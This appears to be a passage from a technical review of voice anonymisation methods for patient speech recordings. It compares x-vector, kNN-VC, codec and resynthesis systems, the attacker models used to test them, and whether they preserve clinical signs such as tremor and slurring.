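4. One neural network combines the content features, the pitch and the new x-vector into a spectrogram, and another turns that into sound.

Step 2 does not use cosine similarity. It uses a score called PLDA, which compares how probable two vectors are if they come from one person with how probable they are if they come from two:

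score = log [ p(a, b | same speaker) / p(a, b | different speakers) ]

The score accounts for how much one person's vector normally varies between recordings. Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020), in *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization*, found that using it protected speakers better than using cosine distance when the attacker also anonymised the comparison recordings.

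Averaging speaker vectors is meant to produce a voice that belongs to nobody, and even a small pool gives a huge number of possible mixtures. Srivastava and colleagues also found that the words were preserved much less well when they averaged fewer vectors. However, if the 100 vectors are drawn at random from the whole pool, the averages differ from one another only about a tenth as much as individual speakers do, so the patients in an anonymised dataset would all sound rather alike.

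Unlike the McAdams method, the x-vector system that Fang and colleagues built discards the patient's own vocal-fold signal. Its last network shapes speech from a plain sine wave at the measured pitch, so any roughness or breathiness in the output has to come from the new x-vector or from traces in the other features.

### Other ways to choose the new vector

Taking the farthest 200 can still reveal identity, because which 200 are farthest depends on the patient. Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* with an attack that requires no training. The attacker, who has recordings of 29 suspects and a copy of the anonymiser, anonymises every suspect's speech, computes an x-vector from each result, and names the suspect whose x-vector is closest to that of the target recording. Random guessing would be right 3.4% of the time.

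| New x-vector | Attacker has the target's original recordings | Attacker has other recordings of the target | Everyone given identical pitch and content features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 from the farthest 200 | 100% | 76.3% | 93% |
| Average of 100 from the whole pool | 100% | 46.3% | 3.5% |
| One random pool speaker | 20% | 11.2% | 3.4% |

The last column shows the effect of the choice of vector alone, because nothing else differs between speakers. With the farthest-200 rule, the attacker still identifies people 93% of the time, so the vector the rule picks is enough to give away the speaker. With random choice, the attacker does no better than guessing, as expected, because the new vector has no connection to the patient.

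Using **one random pool speaker** is therefore attractive, and it needs no training. It also did better than a random average in the first two columns. Averaged voices are so similar that the small differences between them come mostly from the original speaker, and using a different voice each time presumably masks those differences. A trained network was a stronger attack. With the target's original recordings, it identified the right person 33.2% of the time for random single speakers, compared with 20% for the simple attack. Bauer and colleagues point out that the method makes the patient sound like a real person in the pool, which amounts to impersonating that person.

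**Cross-gender choice** gives a man a woman's voice or the reverse. Men's and women's x-vectors form separate clusters, so this moves the voice further from the original. Kuzmin, Luong and colleagues (2024), in *NTU-NPU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge*, found that it raised the EER by only about one percentage point in a system that also added noise. Srivastava and colleagues preferred to pick the gender at random, because always choosing the opposite one gave a higher word error rate (7.19% against 6.88%). Always switching also reveals the original gender to anyone who knows the rule.

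**Adding noise** to the speaker vector blurs it by an amount the developer can choose. In the same system without cross-gender choice, the strongest noise that Kuzmin and colleagues tried raised the EER from 8.78% to 10.45%, but the word error rate more than doubled, from 2.77% to 6.45%. Noise has another attraction, which is that it can come with a mathematical guarantee. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) describes two ways to get one. The first adds carefully measured random noise to the speaker vector, and the second picks a donor voice from a public pool by a partly random rule. Both satisfy this condition for any two original voices x and x′ and any output y:

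P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

With ε = 1, the new vector can change an attacker's odds between two candidates by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If each of a patient's recordings gets a newly drawn vector, these factors multiply. After ten recordings the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee gives little protection to a patient recorded every month. It also covers only the vector, not anything else the anonymiser copies from the recording.

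**Swapping some dimensions** was one team's approach in the 2024 challenge. The team took the pool vector farthest from the patient's and replaced a random selection of its numbers with those of another vector, chosen at random from 500 typical ones (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The farthest vector alone would be the same every time and so easy to trace back, which is probably why the team did this. Swapping makes the result unpredictable, and the mixed vector doesn't belong to anyone but isn't pulled towards the average.

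**Generated vectors** come from an adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial speaker vectors and another learns to tell them from real ones, until the artificial ones are hard to spot. The result should sound like a plausible individual who doesn't exist, which avoids both the sameness of averaged vectors and the impersonation of a real speaker. The 2024 baseline that uses this approach generates a new vector if the first is too similar to the patient's (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more). When Kuzmin and colleagues replaced the adversarial network with a random pool speaker, the results barely changed. The EER went from 27.8% to 28.4%, and the word error rate from 4.40% to 4.33%.

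### Why a new vector does not remove the old speaker

Kuzmin and colleagues' result makes sense if the attacker relies mostly on information outside the speaker vector. In the table above, the attacker still named the right person 46.3% of the time with a random average, which has no connection to the patient. Accuracy fell to chance only when Bauer and colleagues gave everyone the same pitch and content features.

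Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization*, measured the leak by training a network to identify the speaker from one kind of feature at a time. The network was right 94.3% of the time from a full spectrogram, 84.7% from the content features of the x-vector system, which are supposed to contain only the words, and 78.7% from pitch alone.

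Content features leak the speaker's identity because a speech recogniser can recognise words without discarding information about the speaker. Two people's "ah" sounds differ, and a layer inside the recogniser can keep that difference as long as both still count as "ah". Fang and colleagues saw this effect in 2019. When they averaged 100 random pool vectors, the EER was 23.2% with content features from the recogniser's last hidden layer and 29.7% with its final output, which gives only the probability of each speech sound.

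A stricter remedy is vector quantisation, which replaces the features of each slice with the nearest entry in a fixed list. This leaves much less room for individual detail. In Liu and colleagues' test, the network named the speaker from quantised content features only 16.5% of the time. An informed attacker, who has the anonymiser and trains a speaker verifier on its output, also did much worse:

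| Pseudo-speaker | EER, ordinary content features | EER, quantised content features |
|---|---|---|
| The same voice for everyone | 5.7% | 30.8% |
| Random selection from the pool | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Vector from an adversarial network | 14.9% | 36.9% |

Changing the content features added at least 20 points in every row, while replacing random selection with an adversarial network added less than four. But quantisation could distort clinical signs in patients' speech. If the list of entries comes from healthy readers, a slurred "s" has to become the nearest healthy sound. A clean "s" would hide the articulation problem, and a "sh" would make it look like a different one.

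Liu and colleagues also retrained whole systems with a penalty whenever one person's anonymised recordings clustered together. This raised the EER from 13.3% to 27.2% for random selection with ordinary content features. The content features still revealed the speaker 44.4% of the time, and the pitch was unchanged because the system copies it directly from the patient.

The system also preserves timing, because it generates new sound slice by slice from the original content features. Researchers can therefore measure pauses in dementia, but an attacker could also recognise a patient by their speech rhythm.

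### Changing the pitch

Fang and colleagues deliberately left pitch unchanged because accents and intonation carry meaning. But the original pitch can clash with the new voice, for example when a woman's timbre is combined with a man's pitch of 120 hertz. Developers therefore change pitch to make the speech sound more natural as well as to protect privacy.

The mildest change matches the pitch to the pseudo-speaker's average and spread. *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment* and *Deep Learning-based F0 Synthesis for Speaker Anonymization* both describe versions of it. A simple form is:

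new pitch = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) × (old pitch − m₁)

where m₁ and s₁ are the patient's mean and standard deviation, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the pseudo-speaker. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease speaks in a monotone, with a mean of 120 hertz and a standard deviation of 8, and the pseudo-speaker has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 32. A rise of 4 hertz in his speech becomes a rise of 16. The monotone has turned into a lively voice, and a tremor in his pitch is now four times as deep. Shifting the mean without changing the spread would do less damage. The method also needs pitch statistics for every speaker in the pool, as *Deep Learning-based F0 Synthesis for Speaker Anonymization* (2023) notes, so it doesn't suit anonymisers that generate their vectors.

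Other systems scale the pitch at random. The 2024 baseline with the adversarial network multiplies the pitch and energy of each speech sound by separate random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, so a steady pitch of 150 hertz could jump from 90 to 210 between one sound and the next. In Kuzmin and colleagues' tests, this raised the EER from 21.8% to 28.4% and the word error rate from 3.75% to 4.33%. The extra word errors matter little to someone who only wants the words, but for a neurologist, variation that the patient never produced would swamp the flat pitch and loudness of Parkinson's disease.

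Smoothing pulls each pitch value towards the average of its neighbours:

new pitch = (1 − w) × old pitch + w × local average

Kuzmin and colleagues averaged over 32 slices, about a third of a second if slices come every 10 milliseconds. With w = 0.75, the EER rose from 31.4% to 37.5%, and the word error rate hardly changed. But a tremor of five cycles per second completes more than one cycle in that window, so averaging removes most of its depth. Adding random noise as well raised the EER to 43.2% at one setting and to about 40% at others. The team warns that EERs often changed between runs of the same configuration, so the differences between settings may not be meaningful. Noise also makes the pitch irregular, which a clinician could mistake for dysphonia.

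Neither of the team's other scores would have shown this damage. The word error rate does not measure melody, and a program's accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion had already fallen from 71% on original speech to 38% before the team smoothed anything.

Researchers disagree about how much altering pitch improves privacy. Pierre Champion's thesis, *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), found that pitch alone can link recordings of the same speaker, but that altering it did not improve the privacy of the x-vector baseline. Champion concluded that the content features were the main leak. Kuzmin and colleagues did improve privacy by smoothing pitch, but their system used quantised content features, so pitch was probably a larger share of the identifying information that remained. *VoicePrivacy 2022 System Description* (2022) is harder to reconcile with the thesis. It describes a system that discards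 the speaker's pitch and uses a network to generate a new curve from the content features and the new x-vector. This raised the EER of an x-vector baseline by a factor of 2.7. Perhaps the transformations in the thesis left enough of the original curve for a verifier to use, while a generated curve left almost none.

*Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) trains one network to extract pitch and another to extract content features, adding enough random noise inside each to formally limit how much its output can reveal about the speaker. The networks learn to keep the information needed for synthesis despite the noise. Intelligible speech doesn't require a tremor or a slurred consonant, so nothing in the training protects them.

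Generating a new pitch curve has the most serious consequences for diagnosis. The network bases the curve on the words and the new voice, so it replaces a patient's monotone with its typical melody for that sentence. The clinician could not tell from the recording that the melody was not the patient's.

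## Anonymising by rebuilding speech in another voice

An x-vector system leaks the patient's identity through the parts of the recording that it copies. Other voice converters restrict what they copy by reducing the recording to an intermediate description, then generating new speech from it in another person's voice. They have to make up anything the description leaves out, so a sparse description tends to hide the speaker better but lose more signs of the illness.

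Descriptions differ in how much information they can hold. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight carries at most three. A recording with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes up 256,000 bits per second. The four designs below reduce this to roughly 2,500, 660, 280 and 40. These are rough upper limits calculated from the published designs, and the spoken words need very little of that capacity.

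An invented example helps to compare the systems. A man with Parkinson's disease says "I'd like some soup". He pauses for 1.5 seconds before the last word and slurs its "s" so that it sounds halfway to "sh". The "oo" lasts 0.6 seconds, and his pitch wavers through it five times a second. The outcomes described below are inferences from how each system works, not test results.

### kNN-VC

Many recent anonymisers build on kNN-VC, which Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023), in *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*, designed as a simple alternative to more elaborate converters. It works in four steps:

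1. WavLM, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech, turns the recording into frames. Each frame is a list of 1,024 numbers describing 20 milliseconds of sound.
2. WavLM does the same to recordings of the target speaker, whose voice the patient will receive. Five minutes of speech give a pool of about 15,000 frames, and their order doesn't matter.
3. For each of the patient's frames, the program finds the four most similar frames in the pool, by cosine similarity, and averages them.
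4. A vocoder, a network that turns such frames into sound, produces the new recording.

The output contains only the target speaker's frames, and the system never computes a speaker vector. The patient's speech affects only which four frames the program picks. Choosing four frames out of 15,000 carries about 51 bits. The program does this 50 times a second, so the output can carry at most about 2,500 bits per second from the patient's speech.

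The choice of frames can still reveal the speaker. Baas and colleagues first took their frames from WavLM's last layers, which represent the words well, but the converted speech reproduced pitch and loudness badly. They switched to the sixth layer, which keeps prosody but also correlates strongly with the speaker's identity. The method can therefore match the same "oo" from two patients to different frames in the same pool.

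The man's pause should survive almost exactly, because timing always comes from the source recording and his 75 frames of near silence match 75 silent frames from the target. *Voice Conversion for Stuttered Speech, Instruments, Unseen Languages and Textually Described Voices* (2023) uses this to produce fluent speech in the voice of someone who stutters, taking the words from a fluent speaker and the pool from the person who stutters. A 20-millisecond frame is too short to contain a stutter, so only the voice carries over.

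His tremor is less likely to survive. One cycle lasts ten frames, so the output could follow it, but only if the pool contains "oo" frames at suitable pitches and the program picks them in the right order. Averaging four frames from a healthy speaker will probably flatten most of the tremor. Whether his slurred "s" survives depends on the four nearest frames. If all four are clear "s" sounds, the slur disappears, but if two are "s" and two are "sh", the average may sound slurred too.

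The matching step, which hides the speaker, also seems to remove signs of disease. When Franzreb and colleagues skipped it in their Parkinson's study and sent the patients' own frames straight to the vocoder, retrained detectors did as well as on original speech in three of four tests. The team suggests adding target speakers whose voices contain small tremors and abrupt breaks.

kNN-VC also needs a fair amount of target speech, and its quality falls when it has less than about 30 seconds. Selitskiy (2026), in *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space*, replaces the search with a network of 13 million weights that imitates its results, and this makes far fewer word errors. But the network learns from pairs that the search produced, so it probably inherits the search's effect on tremors.

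### Narrowing kNN-VC

In *Private kNN-VC*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025) restricted two parts of the speech separately to find out which parts reveal the speaker's identity after conversion.

The first restriction limits how many ways each speech sound can be pronounced. The program sorts the target's frames into 41 speech sounds, groups each sound's frames into 8, 16 or 32 clusters, and keeps only the centre of each cluster. It then replaces each of the patient's frames with the nearest centre. With eight clusters per sound, the pool shrinks from thousands of frames to at most 328.

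The other restriction is on timing. A network that learned from 24 hours of one person reading aloud predicts how long each sound should last, and the program blends its prediction p with the true duration t:

new duration = w × p + (1 − w) × t

The man's "oo" lasts 30 frames. If the network predicts 8 and w is 0.7, the new vowel lasts about 15 frames, or 0.3 seconds. This makes him harder to recognise by his rhythm, but a clinician measuring how slowly he speaks would get the wrong answer.

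Plain kNN-VC had an equal error rate (EER) of 10.4% against an informed attacker. Replacing the durations entirely, or using 32 clusters with the original durations, raised this to about 22.5%, so both timing and fine variation in pronunciation help to identify speakers. Eight clusters raised the EER to 49.6%, which looks like perfect anonymity.

Most of that last gain came from how the team chose voices. Men received one of 50 male voices and women one of 50 female voices. When the program instead chose at random from all 100, the EER with eight clusters fell to 18.3%. The team then split the voices into two groups, each with equal numbers of male and female voices, and used one group for male speakers and the other for female speakers. The EER rose back to between 48% and 50%. Keeping the two groups separate had made the attacker's verifier less accurate, whatever the gender of the voices.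 The team concluded that the speech probably still contained identifying information that the verifier had not used.

### Neural codec language models

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in a fixed list, and can turn the tokens back into sound. Panariello, Nespoli and colleagues (2023), in *Speaker anonymization using neural audio codec language models*, built an anonymiser around one, using ready-made parts of Bark, an open-source program that reads text aloud:

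1. One network turns the patient's speech into semantic tokens, one per frame, from a list of 10,000. They mainly describe what the person is saying.
2. The program picks one of 130 short clips of other speakers at random. The codec has turned each clip into acoustic tokens, eight per frame, which describe how it sounds.
3. A language model, which continues a sequence of tokens much as a chatbot continues text, receives the semantic tokens and the clip's acoustic tokens. It predicts the first two acoustic tokens of every new frame, which give the rough shape of the sound, and another network fills in the other six.
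4. The codec turns the new tokens into sound.

Only the semantic tokens come from the patient. Each is one of 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits, so 50 tokens per second carry at most about 660 bits. A clip of another speaker sets the output voice, as a speaker vector would, and also affects how the recording conditions sound. This should make the patient's own room and microphone harder to recognise, but Panariello and colleagues suspect that poor clips explain why the word error rate rose from 4.2% to 7.5% on audiobook recordings.

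The language model never receives the patient's pitch, but the correlation between the original and rebuilt pitch curves was about 0.7, not far below the roughly 0.8 achieved by an x-vector system that copies pitch. Either the tokens carry some melody or the model generates a plausible one from the sentence. Neither would do much to preserve a tremor, which is a small movement within one vowel. The man's "oo" would probably come out steady in the voice of the clip, and if the speaker in the clip had a shaky voice, the rebuilt "oo" might carry that speaker's tremor instead.

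His pause should roughly survive as a run of silence tokens. The slurred "s" might have its own token among the 10,000, but the language model could still replace it with a clearer "s" because it has learned to produce likely speech.

*LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the semantic tokens with richer, unrounded features from a layer inside a speech recogniser. Instead of using a speaker vector, it starts the sequence of acoustic tokens with a three-second clip of the target, and the model continues in the same voice. The team tested how much the features reveal by training simple classifiers on them. The classifiers identified the right speaker out of 40 in 29% of cases, compared with 33% for the content features of an earlier codec system, and the speaker's emotion in 55% of cases, compared with 40%.

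So a richer description doesn't have to reveal more about the speaker, because that depends on what the network learned to keep, and this one learned to recognise words. The system also works during live conversation with a half-second delay, which could suit remote consultations. But it gave everyone the same voice from one clip, and the team has not yet tested other clips.

Developers can also reuse programs that clone voices. In *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer*, Muletta, Saaro and colleagues (2026) used XTTSv2, a cloning model trained on 27,000 hours of speech, to imitate pseudo-speakers. The program repeatedly refines its output to balance sounding unlike the patient with staying intelligible. It reached an EER of about 49% across seven European languages without retraining. The team says the model preserves prosodic structure independently of the speaker. If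 so, the output should keep the man's pause, but also any habits of rhythm that an informed attacker could learn to recognise.

### Quantised content features plus pitch

Vector quantisation makes x-vector systems leak less. Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?*, built a whole anonymiser around it. A speech recogniser describes each frame with a list of 256 numbers, h, and the program replaces h with the closest entry e from a dictionary:

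q = the entry eᵢ with the smallest |h − eᵢ|²

During training, the entries move towards the features they replace while the recogniser learns to identify speech sounds from the entries alone. Because there are few entries, training has to use them for differences that matter for the words. The program then measures the patient's pitch and adjusts its average and spread to match the target voice. Finally, a vocoder generates speech from the entries, the pitch and a marker for the target. The marker is a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which speaker in the training data to imitate. It carries no other information about the voice, whereas an x-vector also captures features such as speaking rate.

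A smaller dictionary hides the speaker better but damages the words more. On VCTK, a collection of short English sentences, shrinking the dictionary from 256 entries to 64 raised the EER from 22.9% to 30.0% and the word error rate from 24.1% to 29.1%. The word error rate was much lower when the recogniser worked from wav2vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech network. With 48 entries, it was 10.0%, and the EER was 28.0%.

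Forty-eight entries is roughly one for each distinct sound in English. Each choice carries 5.6 bits, or about 280 bits per second, which is too little to capture the man's half-slurred consonant. The encoding might switch between "s" and "sh" from frame to frame.

But the system passes pitch along separately, so his tremor can survive here even though two wider channels would probably lose it. The tremor's depth would change with how widely the target's pitch varies, and noise added to the pitch curve could mask it. Champion and colleagues found that such noise raised the EER to 40.8%. The pause should also survive, since the system works frame by frame. A tremor in loudness would probably be lost, because the vocoder receives no measure of loudness.

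In the thesis *Anonymizing Speech*, Champion got the best balance between privacy and intelligibility by quantising the pitch as well. This presumably removes any tremor smaller than the gap between two codebook entries. Champion also warns that in noisy recordings the program often picks the wrong entry, which makes the words harder to understand. A patient's phone recording made in a kitchen could therefore lose more than the tests on clean audiobooks suggest.

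### Transcribing and resynthesising

Rebuilding speech from a transcript carries over the least information from the original recording. Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024*, used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe each utterance and the speech synthesiser VITS to read the transcript aloud in one of 904 voices picked at random. At 150 words a minute with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, text carries at most about 40 bits per second.

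The words were well preserved, with a word error rate of 3.75%, about 3.3 points of which came from Whisper's own mistakes. The equal error rate for speaker verification was 48.25%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a program choosing between four emotions got only 30% right, compared with 70% on the original recordings and 25% for guessing.

The man's sentence would be resynthesised as a fluent, healthy "I'd like some soup", because the synthesiser generates its own pauses and pitch and pronounces "s" correctly. The slur could still leave a trace if Whisper wrongly transcribed the slurred word as "shoes".

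Some systems give the synthesiser more information about the original speech. The 2024 baseline with the adversarial network, which Tomashenko and colleagues describe, uses a transcript of speech sounds instead of words. It also takes one pitch value and one loudness value for each of the patient's sounds and scales them at random, but it copies the length of each sound exactly. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025) uses this system as a test case because it leaves the timing unchanged.

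This version would probably restore the man's pause, as long as the transcript marks the silence. It would still lose his tremor, because three cycles of wavering within one "oo" average out to a single pitch value. It would also still lose the slur, because the consonant has to be transcribed as either "s" or "sh".

In the plan for the 2026 challenge, Miao and colleagues ran the same pipeline with and without the copied timing, pitch and loudness, in French, Spanish, English and German. Copying made speakers much easier to identify, lowering the average EER from 40.5% to 11.8%. It only slightly improved a program's recognition of emotion, from 25% to 29%, and it raised the word error rate from 22% to 31%. A clinic might still accept the loss of privacy if it needed the original pauses.

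### Mixing two methods at random

kNN-VC keeps a lot of expression but hides the speaker poorly, and transcribing does the opposite. Li Xinyuan and colleagues combined them by choosing between the two at random for each utterance. The table compares their results with what simple averaging of the two methods would predict. The emotion score is the share of emotions that a program recognised correctly.

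| Share rebuilt from text | EER, predicted | EER, measured | Emotion score, predicted | Emotion score, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 8.0% | – | 56.7% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 21.9% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| 32.5% | 21.0% | 33.9% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| 40% | 24.1% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| 100% | – | 48.3% | – | 30.4% |

The emotion score falls about as fast as averaging predicts, but the EER rises much faster. The team attributes this to a form of data poisoning, in which a small amount of bad training data does disproportionate harm to a model. The attacker trains a verifier on anonymised speech labelled by speaker, but utterances rebuilt from text contain almost nothing about the speaker, so their labels have little connection to the audio.

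Li Xinyuan and colleagues concede that an informed attacker can largely get around this. The attacker could first sort the recordings, since a fluent synthetic reading probably sounds different from a converted one, and then train a verifier only on kNN-VC output. With 40% of the recordings rebuilt from text, the other 60% would then have little more protection than kNN-VC gives alone.

The mixture also makes it harder to follow a patient over time. If the man sent in a recording every month, about five of the twelve in a typical year would lose his own pauses and slurring, and a researcher who didn't know which five might mistake them for good months.

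### Keeping a chosen attribute

A developer can add a small separate channel for information worth keeping, instead of widening the main one. Most work of this kind concerns emotion, because the 2024 challenge required entrants to preserve it. Tomashenko and colleagues describe several approaches.

Some teams added an emotion encoder, a network that summarises the feeling in the original recording as a list of numbers and passes it to the synthesiser. Another team's system guessed which of four emotions the speaker was expressing and used the voice from a clip with the same emotion, so this route carried at most two bits per utterance, much less than an emotion encoder passes on. One team used frame-level distillation, which pushed the codec's description of each frame towards the output of an existing emotion model during training, so that the system could follow changes of feeling within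 a sentence.

In results listed by Kim and colleagues, a later codec system with frame-level distillation scored 49% for emotion, compared with 40% without it. Its EER was also slightly higher, at 18.3% instead of 15.9%. Adding an attribute therefore doesn't have to reduce privacy. But an emotion model isn't trained to represent a tremor or a slurred consonant faithfully, so a clinic couldn't rely on these methods to preserve either.

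*Anonymising Elderly and Pathological Speech* (Ghosh, Jouaiti and colleagues, 2024) presents DDSP-QbE, a converter designed for such speech. It starts with nearly the same matching as kNN-VC. It then adds back the loudness of the patient's recording, the shape of its pitch curve, and its features from WavLM's twelfth layer, which capture expression well. The final stage imitates the source and filter of a real voice, using a buzzing wave at the chosen pitch for the vocal folds, noise for the breath, and a network to set the filters that shape both.

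The team also penalised the system during training whenever the output differed from the original in jitter or shimmer. Jitter is the irregularity in the length of successive vocal-fold cycles, and shimmer is the irregularity in their strength. The version of jitter they used is:

jitter = average of |Tᵢ − mean of the five cycles around i| / average cycle length × 100

where Tᵢ is the length of cycle i. A voice at 120 hertz has cycles of about 8.3 milliseconds, so a typical deviation of 0.083 milliseconds is a jitter of 1%. Matching this average makes the new voice about as irregular as the old one, though not necessarily in the same places.

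The man's tremor has a good chance of surviving in this design because the pitch curve comes from him. A classifier gave the converted speech of elderly people, with and without dementia, the same label as the original 80% of the time, compared with 61% for an earlier converter. The equal error rate (EER) for these speakers was 43%, but Franzreb and colleagues point out that the attacker's verifier had trained only on original speech, which makes anonymisers look safer than they are. An informed attacker could learn from everything DDSP-QbE carries over from the patient's speech.

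Ghosh, Sinha and Stober (2026), in *DDSP-QbE++*, improved the artificial vocal folds. The buzzing wave jumps sharply once per cycle, which in digital sound creates false frequencies that make the voice harsh. The new version smooths the jump and switches the buzz off during sounds that don't use the vocal folds, such as "s". An automatic rating of sound quality rose from 2.6 to 2.9 out of 5, and the share of wrongly recognised letters fell from 10.1% to 7.9%. The EER stayed at 44%, again against an attacker that had not trained on anonymised speech.

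### Controlling which disease markers pass

In *Controllable Voice Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Disease Detection from Speech* (2026), Luks, Teixeira and colleagues propose letting the user choose which health information to keep and which to hide. They want to measure how anonymisation affects a disease's markers, separate those markers from other features, and then control each one when generating the new speech.

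The team looks to residual vector quantisation for the separation. A first dictionary gives a rough version of a value, a second describes the remaining error, and so on. If the value is 7.3 and the first dictionary contains 0, 5 and 10, the program picks 5 and has 2.3 left over. If the second contains −2, 0 and 2, it picks 2, for a total of 7. The team hopes that different levels will hold different kinds of information, so that a developer could pass on the level that holds a tremor and block one that mostly identifies the speaker. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, and a tremor and a speaker's habitual pitch could easily end up on the same level.

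So far the team has preliminary results for timing only. When it blends the real durations with predicted ones, much as *Private kNN-VC* does, the EER rises steadily while speech recognition worsens only gradually. The team notes that this blending makes sense only if the disease markers don't depend on the durations, and for the man with Parkinson's they partly do. The current system can blur durations but not set them precisely, so it couldn't yet disguise his usual rhythm while keeping his 1.5-second pause.

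## When speech counts as anonymous: attackers, measures and law

An equal error rate (EER) always depends on the attacker as well as the anonymiser, so comparing the EERs of DDSP-QbE and kNN-VC would be misleading. Only kNN-VC faced an attacker trained on the anonymiser's own output.

Whether a recording is anonymous depends on the attacker. It is anonymous to a given attacker if they can name the speaker hardly more often than by guessing, even when they use everything available to them. The same file can be anonymous to a stranger who has one podcast clip of the patient, but not to the clinic, which still has the original and could match the two recordings by their words and pauses.

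### The game between user and attacker

Researchers test anonymisers by simulating an attack. In the version in Panariello's *Voice Anonymization* (2025), a user passes every recording through one anonymiser and shares the results, called trial recordings. The attacker obtains these and also has some named recordings, called enrolment recordings, of people who may be among the speakers. A speaker verifier scores how closely each trial recording matches each enrolled person's voice. The attacker wants only to identify the speakers, not to recover the original sound. For the clinic, the trial recordings would be its anonymised reading passages, and the enrolment recordings might be voicemails or online videos.

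The rules give the attacker a good deal of help. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 1,496 trial recordings from 40 audiobook readers and 438 enrolment recordings from 29 of those readers. Attackers also received a written description of the anonymiser, its software where available, and 104,014 recordings of 921 other readers, before and after anonymisation. They did not receive the random numbers the anonymiser drew for each recording.

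The 2026 challenge makes the attacker's task harder in one respect. Earlier editions compared women only with women and men only with men. Miao and colleagues added pairs of different genders because a real attacker doesn't know whether the anonymiser has changed the speaker's gender.

### What the attacker knows

Early studies assumed the attacker did not know the speech had been altered. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, objected that privacy then depends on keeping the method secret, an approach security engineers rejected long ago. They proposed grading attackers by how much they know, and the challenges adopted a version of this scale.

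| Attacker | Enrolment recordings | Verifier trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised | Original speech |
| Informed ("semi-informed" in the challenges) | Anonymised | Anonymised speech |
| Fully informed | Anonymised, with the pseudo-speakers used for the trial recordings | Anonymised speech |

An informed attacker can train a verifier without patient data by downloading the anonymiser, running a public collection of labelled speech through it, and training on the output. This threat is realistic because many anonymisers are open source. A fully informed attacker also knows which pseudo-speaker the anonymiser assigned to each recording. Researchers seldom test this case, and Panariello cites an argument that it would be a failure of security rather than privacy, since someone must have leaked the assignments.

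The choice of attacker can decide the result. Srivastava and colleagues used a neural voice converter that picked a new target voice for each recording. Against an ignorant attacker with an i-vector verifier, the equal error rate (EER) was 49.85%, about the same as guessing. When the attacker retrained the verifier on converted speech, the EER fell to 10.53%, not far above the 4.61% for unaltered speech. The converter failed to hide the speaker from this attacker even though it had also ruined the words. A speech recogniser trained on converted speech had a word error rate of 115%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors.

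Anonymised speech looks safe when tested against a verifier trained on original speech, because that verifier relies on timbre. Timbre separates people well in original speech, but the anonymiser has replaced it, so the verifier ends up comparing pseudo-speakers. In anonymised training data, timbre no longer predicts who is speaking, so a verifier trained on that data learns to use cues that still do, such as rhythm, pitch habits or traces of identity in the content features.

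Even a test with an informed attacker can overstate privacy if the attacker's training data don't match the recordings under attack. In *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation* (Panariello, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), the worst published case overstated protection by 74% in relative terms, like reporting a true EER of 20% as about 35%. The paper also introduces a check that flagged every such case it reports.

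Tomashenko and colleagues define an anonymiser's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. Nobody can try every attacker, so a published equal error rate (EER) is an upper limit on the protection. Better attackers in the Attacker Challenge lowered the published EERs.

### A new pseudo-speaker for every recording

An anonymiser could give each patient one pseudo-speaker and use it for all their recordings. When Srivastava and colleagues tried this, an informed attacker with an x-vector verifier had an equal error rate (EER) of 43%. The attacker had also anonymised the enrolment recordings, but with different pseudo-speakers, so the two sets of recordings no longer matched. An attacker who knew the assignments had an EER of 0.20%, compared with 4.31% for unaltered speech, so the pseudo-speakers identified people more reliably than their own voices did.

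An attacker without the assignments could still group a patient's recordings, because they would all share a voice. A single revealing remark in one recording would then identify the patient in all of them.

The challenges now require the anonymiser to choose a pseudo-speaker for each recording separately, without knowing who is speaking. Giving everyone the same voice also meets this rule, because it doesn't distinguish between speakers. The rule also makes tests more reliable, because if each speaker kept one pseudo-speaker, the attacker's verifier might learn to recognise the pseudo-speakers instead of the real speakers.

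But if a dataset links each patient's recordings with a code, an attacker can use the code to group them, which the changing voices were meant to prevent.

### What an equal error rate leaves out

The EER was designed for questions such as whether a caller to a bank is the customer they claim to be. An attacker with a shared dataset usually wants to know instead who on a long list is speaking. Fischer-Hübner, Klakow and colleagues report in *Privacy in Speech and Language Technology* that the international standard for testing biometric systems has explicitly deprecated the EER for reporting performance since 2021.

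This calculation and the two that follow are illustrations, not published results. Suppose an attacker has one anonymised recording and 1,000 named candidates, one of whom is the speaker. At an EER of 20%, the verifier wrongly accepts about 200 of the other 999 people and has an 80% chance of accepting the true speaker. The attacker is left with about 200 names, each with a 0.4% chance of being right. That is four times better than guessing, but not enough to identify the speaker.

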